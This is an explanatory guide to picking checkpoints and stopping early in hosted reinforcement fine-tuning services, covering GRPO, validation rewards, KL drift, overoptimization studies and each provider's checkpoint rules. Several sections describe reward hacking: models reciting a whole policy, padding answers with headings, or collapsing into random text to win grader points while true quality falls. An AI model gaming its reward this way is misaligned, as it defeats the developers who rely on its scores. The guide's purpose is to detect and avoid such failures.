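# Choosing checkpoints and stopping early in reinforcement fine-tuning

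## What are checkpoints in reinforcement fine-tuning, and why must one be chosen?

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on a particular task. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a numeric reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer supplies the grader, which can be a short program or a second language model with scoring instructions. A run makes many such adjustments, and the training system periodically saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint. When the run ends, the customer may have several checkpoints from different points in training, but will normally deploy only one.

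Several cloud companies sell RFT as a hosted service, in which the customer uploads prompts and a grader and the company runs the training on its own machines. Amazon's Bedrock platform has offered it since December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains*, 2025), and by August 2026 the service covered three models (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). As of June 2026, Microsoft's service covers OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5 (Microsoft, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*). OpenAI is winding down its own service. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the service could train with RFT. As of November 2026, OpenAI planned to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. OpenAI's developer guide,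 *Reinforcement fine-tuning* (June 2026 version), is still worth reading because it works through one task with a complete grader.

### One training step

The task in OpenAI's guide is to answer security questionnaires for a fictional company. A typical prompt is "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The model must return a "compliant" label of "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a brief explanation based on the company's security policy. A simple program gives the label 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A second language model compares the explanation with a reference explanation and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the two scores.

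Training proceeds in steps. A step begins with a batch, which is a handful of prompts from the customer's training examples. The model then writes several answers to each prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ, and the grader scores every one of them. Suppose the model has written four answers to the question about the security team, where the correct label is "yes":

| Label in the answer | Label score | Explanation score | Reward | Advantage |
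|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| needs review | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| no | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

The last column shows how one common algorithm turns rewards into a direction for training. In August 2026 AWS named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the method on Bedrock; OpenAI's guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates", the wider family to which GRPO belongs. As *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the method, it standardizes the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt:

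advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the group average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.40. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called "clipping" keeps each step small. The algorithm then repeats the process with the next batch.

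If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the formula makes every advantage zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness of GRPO for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. It is also why OpenAI tells customers that RFT cannot help a model that always gets the lowest possible score or always gets the highest. The formula also divides by the spread of the rewards, so when a group is nearly tied, small differences in reward can produce advantages as large as big differences do. Once all four answers carry the right label, their ranking depends only on the explanation score, and the model moves toward whatever kind of explanation the grading model scores higher, even if a human reader would see no difference.

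An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained small models for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, ten in all. Each step used 8 questions with 8 answers to each, so 64 graded answers. With a training set of 7,500 school mathematics problems, 1,000 steps is slightly more than one epoch. With another set, which they had cut to 2,000 problems, it is four epochs, so the model trains on each problem about four times.

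### Training reward and validation reward

During the run, the customer watches the training reward and the validation reward. Training reward (`train_reward_mean` in OpenAI's and Microsoft's services) is the grader's average score on the answers from the current step. Validation reward (`valid_reward_mean`) is the same grader's average score on answers to held-out prompts, which the algorithm never uses to change the weights.

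Training reward fluctuates even when the model hasn't changed, because each batch contains different prompts. If a model averages 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, a batch of six easy and two hard questions gives a training reward of 0.7, while a batch of two easy and six hard gives 0.5. OpenAI therefore warns that values from different steps are not directly comparable, and Microsoft advises customers to look at the trend. Validation reward is steadier because it is measured on the same prompts each time.

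The validation reward, though steadier, is still imprecise. An event log in OpenAI's guide records a run at step 10 of 20, with a training reward of 0.42 and a validation reward of 0.675. The token counts in the log imply that the grader scored about 500 training answers at that step but only 20 validation answers. With 20 answers, changing one score from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.05. Because the model answers partly at random, the same checkpoint could easily get a somewhat different validation reward if it were tested again.

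The log also shows why the gap between training and validation reward at one moment means little. Validation reward was about 0.25 higher than training reward. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out questions were easier. Fireworks AI, another hosted service, says in undated documentation that a large gap suggests overfitting. That is a reasonable hint if the questions in both sets are equally hard. If nobody has checked this, it is safer to look at whether the gap has grown since the start of the run.

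A careful customer divides the available examples into three sets, each with its own job:

- The **training set** supplies the prompts whose graded answers change the model.
- The **validation set** serves to compare checkpoints and choose among them.
- The **test set** serves to measure the checkpoint after the choice, and for nothing else.

The test set must not be used to choose the checkpoint, because the winner of any comparison scores well partly through luck on the particular questions used. Fresh questions give a fairer measure. If the customer switches to another checkpoint because of poor test results, the test set has become a second validation set, and a fair measurement now requires new examples.

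The names "validation" and "test" cause some confusion. OpenAI asks customers to upload a training file and a "test" file, but the service uses the "test" file for validation. The same guide also recommends trying a checkpoint on a held-out test set, which has to be a third file that the customer keeps back. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred training examples, and AWS suggests 100 to 200. Every example used for validation or testing is one fewer for training, so with this little data it is tempting to skip the test set.

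### Overfitting and reward hacking

OpenAI warns that a model with a high training reward may have overfit to the training data, or may have learned to get high scores from the grader without being correct.

A model overfits when it does well on the examples used for training or selection but worse on new ones. One of OpenAI's sample training questions is "Is your software SOC 2, ISO 27001, or similarly certified?" (SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are common security standards). The correct label is "yes" because the policy mentions SOC 2. Suppose the model trains on this question over many epochs and learns to answer "yes" to anything about certificates. It earns a perfect training reward on the question. Then a real client asks whether the company holds ISO 27001. The policy doesn't mention that standard, so the label should be "needs review", but the model still answers "yes". A validation set with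 a few questions like this would reveal the problem, because validation reward would stall or fall while training reward kept rising, which is how AWS describes overfitting.

Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. Suppose the model learns to label every answer "yes" and recite the whole security policy as its explanation. Suppose also that the grading model gives the explanation full marks because the policy includes the content of the reference explanation. In OpenAI's sample data, the correct label is "yes" for two of the three training questions and two of the three held-out ones. These answers would therefore score 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1.0, or about 0.83, on both sets, even though no client would want them.

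In this example, validation reward gives no warning. The trick also works on questions the model has never seen, because the same grader scores them and misses the same flaw. Microsoft tells customers that a marked divergence between training and validation reward is a sign of possible reward hacking. That can be true when an exploit depends on something specific to the training prompts, but a general exploit raises both curves together. OpenAI's service reports each grader's score separately, and here the label score would stay at 0.67 while the explanation score reached 1.0. Reading ten answers would reveal the problem faster. To detect this kind of failure from metrics, the customer needs an independent score, meaning a measure of quality on held-out prompts that was not used as the reward, such as ratings from the company's own security staff.

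The term is older than RFT services. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) traces it to two 2016 papers and applies it to text that scores highly but reads badly. That paper comes from the earlier practice of training language models on a learned model of human preferences, but the underlying problem is the same in RFT. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and that optimizing a proxy hard enough can lead to overoptimization, where true quality falls while the reward still rises.

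### Measuring how far the model has moved

Every step moves the model a little further from where it started. This movement is called drift, and it is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over answers, and it is zero when they are identical.

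A case with only two possible answers shows the arithmetic. Before training, the model answers a certain question with "yes" half the time and "needs review" half the time. After training it answers "yes" in 90% of cases and "needs review" in 10%. For each answer, divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm, then average the results, weighting each answer by how often the trained model gives it:

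0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The divergence is measured in nats, which means it is calculated with the natural logarithm. If training went on until the split was 99 to 1, the divergence would be about 0.64 nats. The divergence also depends on the direction of measurement. Weighting by the starting model's probabilities (50/50) instead gives about 0.51 nats for the move from 50/50 to 90/10, so two KL figures are comparable only if they are measured in the same direction. Real answers consist of many words, and the divergence accumulates over them, so a figure per word and a figure per answer can differ enormously for the same model.

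KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved. The same move of 0.37 nats is an improvement if "yes" was the correct label and a decline if "needs review" was. The measure is useful because a high reward is more suspect when the model has drifted far than when it is close to the starting point and still behaves much like a model people already know. Many training set-ups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the penalty is meant to keep the model from producing poor language that the grader scores highly.

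### The decision

Nguyen and colleagues report that quality can vary drastically among the checkpoints of a run, even between nearby steps, and that the last checkpoint is not guaranteed to be the best. The differences in their own figures are less drastic. On a benchmark of 500 competition problems, one of their models solved 17.5% at the last checkpoint and 18.2% at the checkpoint with the best validation reward; for another model, the figures were 75.1% and 75.4%. On a much smaller benchmark, the last checkpoint sometimes scored higher, which suggests that no simple rule always picks the best checkpoint. These figures are averages over three runs with models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so the differences could be larger or smaller in the bigger models that hosted services train.

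Experienced researchers also make this choice case by case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an internal version of OpenAI's RFT service to study what happens when a grader rewards bad advice or insecure code. For runs with a grader that rewarded good answers, the researchers took a checkpoint from shortly after the reward stopped rising. For most of the runs that rewarded bad answers, they took the last checkpoint at which the share of incoherent answers was still below a set limit. One run collapsed and never reached a high reward, and they picked its checkpoint arbitrarily.

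The customer with the security questionnaire might have saved models from steps 10, 15 and 20, with validation rewards of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.76. The model from step 20 may well be the best, but its lead is only 0.02. Over a validation set of 20 answers, that adds up to less than half the reward for one good answer. The grader would also have scored a recital of the security policy as highly as a proper explanation. The customer must choose one of the three models to answer real clients, and the rewards alone are not enough to make that choice.

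## Why can a later checkpoint be worse although its reward is higher?

A grader's score reflects both the quality the customer wants and the grader's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grading model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training raises this sum, regardless of which part the increase comes from. Early in a run, the model can usually raise its score most easily by giving better answers. Once it has made the obvious improvements, it may gain points more easily by giving answers that the grader overrates.

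The three checkpoints in the security questionnaire example have validation rewards of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.76. If the company's security staff would rate their answers at 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the grader overrates them by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.21. Overoptimization occurs between steps 15 and 20, when the reward rises by 0.02 although quality falls by 0.07, because the overrating grows by 0.09.

### The 2022 experiment

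Observing this requires knowing the true quality at many points in a run, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model, which is a language model adapted to score answers, as the true quality. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and was used to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

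They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. A larger n means stronger optimization. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward, much as a grader's score is in RFT.

One of the prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, according to the proxy, was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was about a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic (with 30,000 answers the winner was a pothole, which has a slightly higher gold score than the sponge), but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and shift the scores so that the starting model gets zero.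 Then:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality improves with drift, and β how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several against the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting model.

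### Where the peak lies

For RFT, the reinforcement learning curve is the relevant one. Its slope is α − β log d − β. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

log d* = α/β − 1

If we put this back into the formula, the bracket becomes α − (α − β) = β, so the gold score at the peak is βd*. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, log d* is 2.33, d* is about 10.3 and the score is about 3.1. Further along, the curve falls quite steeply:

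| d | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (half of d*) | 2.6 | 85% |
| 10.3 (d*) | 3.1 | 100% |
| 20.6 (twice d*) | 1.9 | 61% |
| 28.0 (2.72 times d*) | 0.0 | 0% |

The shares in the last column are the same for every α and β, and they can be related to training time. In the runs without a KL penalty (a penalty acted much like early stopping in this set-up), the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew approximately in proportion to the steps. On this curve, a run half as long as the ideal one loses 15% of the possible gain, and a run twice as long loses 39%.

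A better grader moves the peak to a much larger d. Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α. If β in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.3, d* would be about 20 and the score at the peak about 5. The size of the trained model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A customer can't calculate d* for a real run, because α and β describe the gold score. Fitting them would require the true quality of several checkpoints, and a customer who had that could simply look for the best one. The proxy score can't be used instead, because its curve doesn't show where quality peaked. Gao and colleagues found that it kept rising past the peak, roughly in proportion to d at high drift, and they could not find a formula that fitted it well.

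True quality can fall while the reward rises only if the grader's errors get worse as the answers change. If the errors were random noise, unrelated to quality, some of the training effort would go into lucky scores, but true quality would still rise with the reward. In the simplest model, with noise that varies as much as quality does, half of every point of reward gained is real improvement. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of an error that grows. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the grader's accuracy among the best answers matters, not its average accuracy. So a grader that agrees with experts about the starting model's answers may still be unreliable for the answers at step 500.

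*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Both works concern learned preferences and older models. An RFT grader is more often a program or a general language model with instructions, so the formula may not hold for it.

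### Three causes of a late decline

The 2022 experiment isolates one cause, a faulty grader. In practice, a later checkpoint can be worse for at least three reasons, each with different signs.

The model may exploit the grader, as with the recited security policy, or memorize the training prompts, as with the question about certificates. It may also really improve at the graded task but lose an ability that nobody scores. A model trained on security questionnaires might get worse at writing e-mails to the same clients, and even an expert rating its questionnaires would not notice.

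| Cause | Training reward | Validation reward | Independent score on the task | Tests of other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited grader | rises | rises | falls | vary |
| Memorized prompts | rises | stalls or falls | stalls or falls | vary |
| Damage to unscored abilities | rises | rises | rises | fall |

Some runs break down, and the reward falls too. In a run on 321 training prompts described in *Autorubric* (2026), the validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The average score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third epoch to 0.698 in the fifth. A customer watching the curves can see this kind of failure, but the runs below are harder to catch because the reward kept rising.

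### Runs in which the reward rose and quality fell

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, without using known correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise. The independent score was accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems.

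On DAPO, a training set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as in a control run that used the true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence rose sharply. By then the model was writing essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the problem, which maximizes a reward based only on agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues formally that such a reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

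In a variation on the experiment, Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the starting model once and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. Some of the fixed answers were surely wrong, but the model could no longer change the target by changing its behaviour. Researchers still disagree about when training without true answers works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled. Few RFT customers would grade by majority vote anyway.

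A more typical choice is a separate grading model that stays the same throughout the run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested one at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In one set of runs, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was correct, and in another, a program compared the final answer with the true one. With the grading model, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 0.726 and then declined, while the reward on the same problems kept rising. With the program, accuracy peaked at 0.773.

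The grading model could solve only about 67% of the held-out problems itself, so the model in training soon surpassed it. The researchers sampled the grader's verdict on each solution eight times and used the average as the reward. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

For open-ended tasks, many developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with two graders and otherwise identical settings. On answers from the starting model, grades from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, matched those from a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of the criteria. Grades from GPT-OSS-120B matched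 the panel's on 92%.

The difference between the graders changed the outcome of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the run with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The run with the stronger grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at a checkpoint, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% early in the run to 65%. A common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

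Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same comparison on science questions, bringing the total to four runs. In all four, the training grader's score was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. A customer who picked the checkpoint with the highest reward would therefore have picked one at or near the end of training, even in the runs where quality had already peaked.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the decline in more detail. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps they tested the model on prompts from a different benchmark, and had the answers scored both by GPT-4o-mini and by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. In the medical run with the largest model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed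 to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for all six runs:

| Model size (parameters) | Medical: best | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Each "best" figure is the highest of about 30 measurements, so luck will have inflated it a little. But luck can hardly explain drops of 16 to 22 points in science. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

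Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which slowed the decline. On the medical questions, however, the best checkpoints trained this way scored between 30.6% and 31.5%, against 31.2% for the best checkpoint of the ordinary run. Someone who could find that checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from the change.

There are three reasons for caution about these rubric results. First, the independent scores come mostly from other models, which also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down but could not make a rising curve fall, though they concede that a judge's errors might change as the answers change. Second, the decline depends on the test prompts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader runs, the panel scores mostly levelled off on held-out prompts of the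 kind used in training, and fell more clearly on HealthBench. Third, both teams saw the decline with the same cheap grader. However, *MetaRubric* (2026) also reports training reward rising while a panel of stronger judges gave the answers lower scores, and found that the grader often gave credit for content that was missing altogether.

### Runs with exact rewards

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a program that checks the answer "hard to game when the proxy equals the goal". In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the control run with true answers kept improving gradually after the majority-vote run had collapsed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewarded models for code that a proof checker accepts. Training reward and the held-out success rate moved together throughout, and in one run the success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. Several of the best runs were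 still improving when their training budget ran out.

These runs differ from others because the check stays correct however strange the answers become. A padded proof with impressive headings still fails if one step is wrong. The check should also cover what the developer wants. If a customer needs clear explanations, a program that checks only the final number is an incomplete grader, even if it is free of errors.

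A model can memorize its training problems even when the reward is exact. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. After the fifth epoch, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight problems. Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct almost reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a held-out mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to do the same and gained 29.7 points. The researchers conclude that the Llama model had largely memorized the problems, and that the Qwen model kept learning for longer because it had already been trained in mathematics.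 After the training reward levelled off, held-out mathematics results changed by only a few points for either model.

Training and validation reward can diverge even when the reward is checkable. This happened in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed the proof. Partial credit can't fully explain the divergence, because the proof-checking runs in which the two rewards moved together also used it. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training and validation reward with exact answers than with a grading model. An exact reward protects against an exploited grader, but the customer still needs held-out prompts to detect memorization.

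### Abilities that nobody scores

Reinforcement fine-tuning can damage skills outside the graded task, whatever the grader. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found that open models trained to reason with reinforcement learning had become worse at basic skills such as perception (reading an image correctly) and faithfulness. They attribute the risk to long training with nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

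The answers that the grader scores can also get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts, but the same three judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

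A model can lose the ability to solve some problems even while its accuracy stays stable. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracked which problems a small reasoning model could solve in repeated attempts during training with exact rewards. On a set of olympiad problems, the model at step 30 solved 13 that the starting model couldn't, but failed 22 that the starting model could solve. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61.

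*Agentic-OPD* (2026) tested 100 checkpoints from a run in which a model learned to answer questions by searching for information. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of the checkpoints. Not all of this difference is forgetting. If the model answers partly at random, a task that it solves 5% of the time has an 88% chance of being solved by at least three of 100 checkpoints, even if the model never changes.

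Whether such losses matter depends on how the customer will use the model. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for up to 32 epochs. The accuracy of its most likely answer peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs and then levelled off, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell markedly after only 4 epochs. Deploying a late checkpoint from that run would do little harm if the customer shows each client one answer, but a much earlier one would be better if the customer generates 16 answers and has an expert pick the best.

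## Which checkpoints do hosted services keep, and how does a customer get them?

A customer can deploy an earlier checkpoint only if the service saved it, kept it and lets the customer run it. The services differ on all three points, and some are closing. OpenAI began shutting down its fine-tuning platform in May 2026, and Fireworks AI had removed its managed RFT service by early December.

| Service and date of the rules | Checkpoints kept | How the customer uses them |
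|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The three with the highest validation reward, plus a snapshot at each pause | By model name, like any other fine-tuned model |
| Microsoft Foundry, May and June 2026 | The latest one when a job pauses; for supervised jobs, the last three epochs | Deploys one by its ID |
| Amazon Bedrock, February 2026 | Intermediate checkpoints | Evaluates them and selects one |
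| Amazon SageMaker with Nova models, August 2026 | Intermediate checkpoints, stored apart from the final model | Evaluates a checkpoint; imports the fine-tuned model into Bedrock |
| Fireworks AI's Training API, June and October 2026 | The final one, and any others the customer's code saves | Turns a suitable save into a deployable model |

### OpenAI

OpenAI saves a full checkpoint at each validation step, when it measures the validation reward, and keeps the three checkpoints with the highest. Suppose the security questionnaire run continues to step 30, with validation every five steps:

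| Step | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation reward | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

When training ends, the customer has the models from steps 20, 25 and 30. The model from step 15 is gone because OpenAI ranks checkpoints only by their average grader score, although the company's security staff preferred that model to the one from step 20.

The customer can find the surviving checkpoints in OpenAI's dashboard or list them through the API. In the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *List fine-tuning checkpoints*, each entry has a step number, metrics and a model name, which ends in "ckpt-step-2000" in the example. The metrics are losses and token accuracies, which are used for supervised fine-tuning, and there is no field for the reward. An RFT customer therefore has to use the step number to look up the validation reward in the job's event log.

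Pausing gives the customer a checkpoint that doesn't depend on the ranking. When the customer pauses a job, OpenAI saves a snapshot at the current step and stops training. Once the snapshot has passed a safety screening, the customer can use it like any other fine-tuned model, for example by running it on a test set. Resuming the job continues training from that snapshot until the job ends or the customer pauses it again. OpenAI's reference page *Jobs* still listed the pause and resume calls in August 2026.

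The drawback is that the customer has to decide during the run. In the event log in OpenAI's guide, one complete step took 732 seconds, or about 12 minutes. At that speed, a 20-step job lasts about four hours, and a customer who wants the model from a particular step has only a few minutes to send the request. But OpenAI doesn't charge for the time safety evaluations take, so a pause mainly adds waiting time.

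The safety screening can also rule out a checkpoint that does its task well. OpenAI tests a finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts, each with its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed.

OpenAI stored validation results separately from the models. At every validation step, it added the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output to its Evals product. A customer could therefore still read the answers from step 15 after OpenAI had discarded the model from that step. The answers could show that the discarded model was better than the ones OpenAI kept, but the customer couldn't recover it.

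OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it did the same for those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers have until January 6, 2027 to create new jobs.

The most important date for RFT is October 23, 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini. As of August, it planned to shut down the model's fine-tuned versions too, so every checkpoint that customers had trained from o4-mini would stop working that day. RFT would also end about eleven weeks before the final date for fine-tuning jobs in general. Customers can use a fine-tuned model only as long as OpenAI runs its base model. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement, and customers can reuse their prompts and grading instructions, but they can't transfer the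 training in their checkpoints. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep access to a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with its sales team.

OpenAI planned a separate schedule for Evals, which holds the validation results: it would become read-only on October 31, 2026 and shut down on November 30. OpenAI directs users to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. Anyone who wants to explain later why they chose a checkpoint needs their own copy of the answers and scores.

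### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, also evaluates the model on the validation data at regular intervals. The customer can set the interval, in training steps, or leave it to the service. An evaluation at step 40, for example, doesn't guarantee that the customer can deploy the model from that step.

According to Microsoft's June 2026 guide to RFT, the service automatically pauses a job when training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the most recent checkpoint or resume training. If the customer resumes the job, billing continues with no further cost limit.

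The cost limit determines where this checkpoint falls. If each step costs $25, the pause comes after 200 steps. If a more expensive grading model raises that to $40, the pause comes after 125. The timing doesn't depend on how good the model is, so a customer who deploys the paused version without testing it can't know how well it will perform.

According to the May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the service saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch. When the job finishes, the customer can deploy the final model or the checkpoint from either of the two epochs before it. However, Microsoft wrote these instructions for supervised fine-tuning and refers RFT customers to a separate guide, so the same rule may not apply to RFT.

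If it did apply, the customer's choice of checkpoints would depend heavily on the length of an epoch. After a run like Nguyen and colleagues', with four epochs in 1,000 steps, the customer would have the models from steps 500, 750 and 1,000. After a run of one epoch, they would have only the final model. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this one doesn't depend on the reward, but it always discards the earliest checkpoints in a long run.

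According to the same May guide, customers can also pause a job themselves if it uses an OpenAI model, is running and has completed at least one step. Microsoft then runs safety evaluations and creates a deployable checkpoint. The instructions are again for supervised jobs, but the $5,000 pause works in much the same way and applies to RFT. Pausing at a chosen step is therefore probably the most dependable way to get an intermediate RFT checkpoint from Foundry, and a short trial job would confirm it.

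The customer can find saved checkpoints with the call described in Microsoft's *List fine-tuning checkpoints*. In June 2026, the call returned up to ten entries at a time by default. To deploy a checkpoint, the customer uses its ID in place of the final model's ID. The customer can also copy checkpoints to another Foundry resource or subscription.

Foundry charges an hourly hosting fee for each deployed model, even when nobody is using it, so a customer who deploys three checkpoints to compare them pays three fees. Microsoft suggests a "Developer" deployment for this kind of testing. Microsoft deletes any deployment that nobody has used for 15 days, but the model remains and the customer can deploy it again.

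Microsoft described GPT-5 fine-tuning as a private preview in May 2026 and as generally available by mid-June, though still by invitation. Foundry offers RFT for two models, o4-mini and GPT-5. OpenAI is retiring the same versions from its own API, o4-mini in October and GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. Those dates don't determine how long Microsoft will keep the models, so a customer planning a long project on Foundry should ask Microsoft how long they will be available.

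### Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker

Amazon has two routes to RFT. Bedrock automates most of the work, while SageMaker gives customers more control over the training job.

Amazon Bedrock customers can access checkpoints from the middle of a run. According to AWS's announcement *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (February 2026), they can use these checkpoints to evaluate and debug the model and to select the best-performing version. In April 2026, AWS wrote that a job continues until the training data runs out or the customer stops it at a chosen checkpoint. The three models available at that time were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

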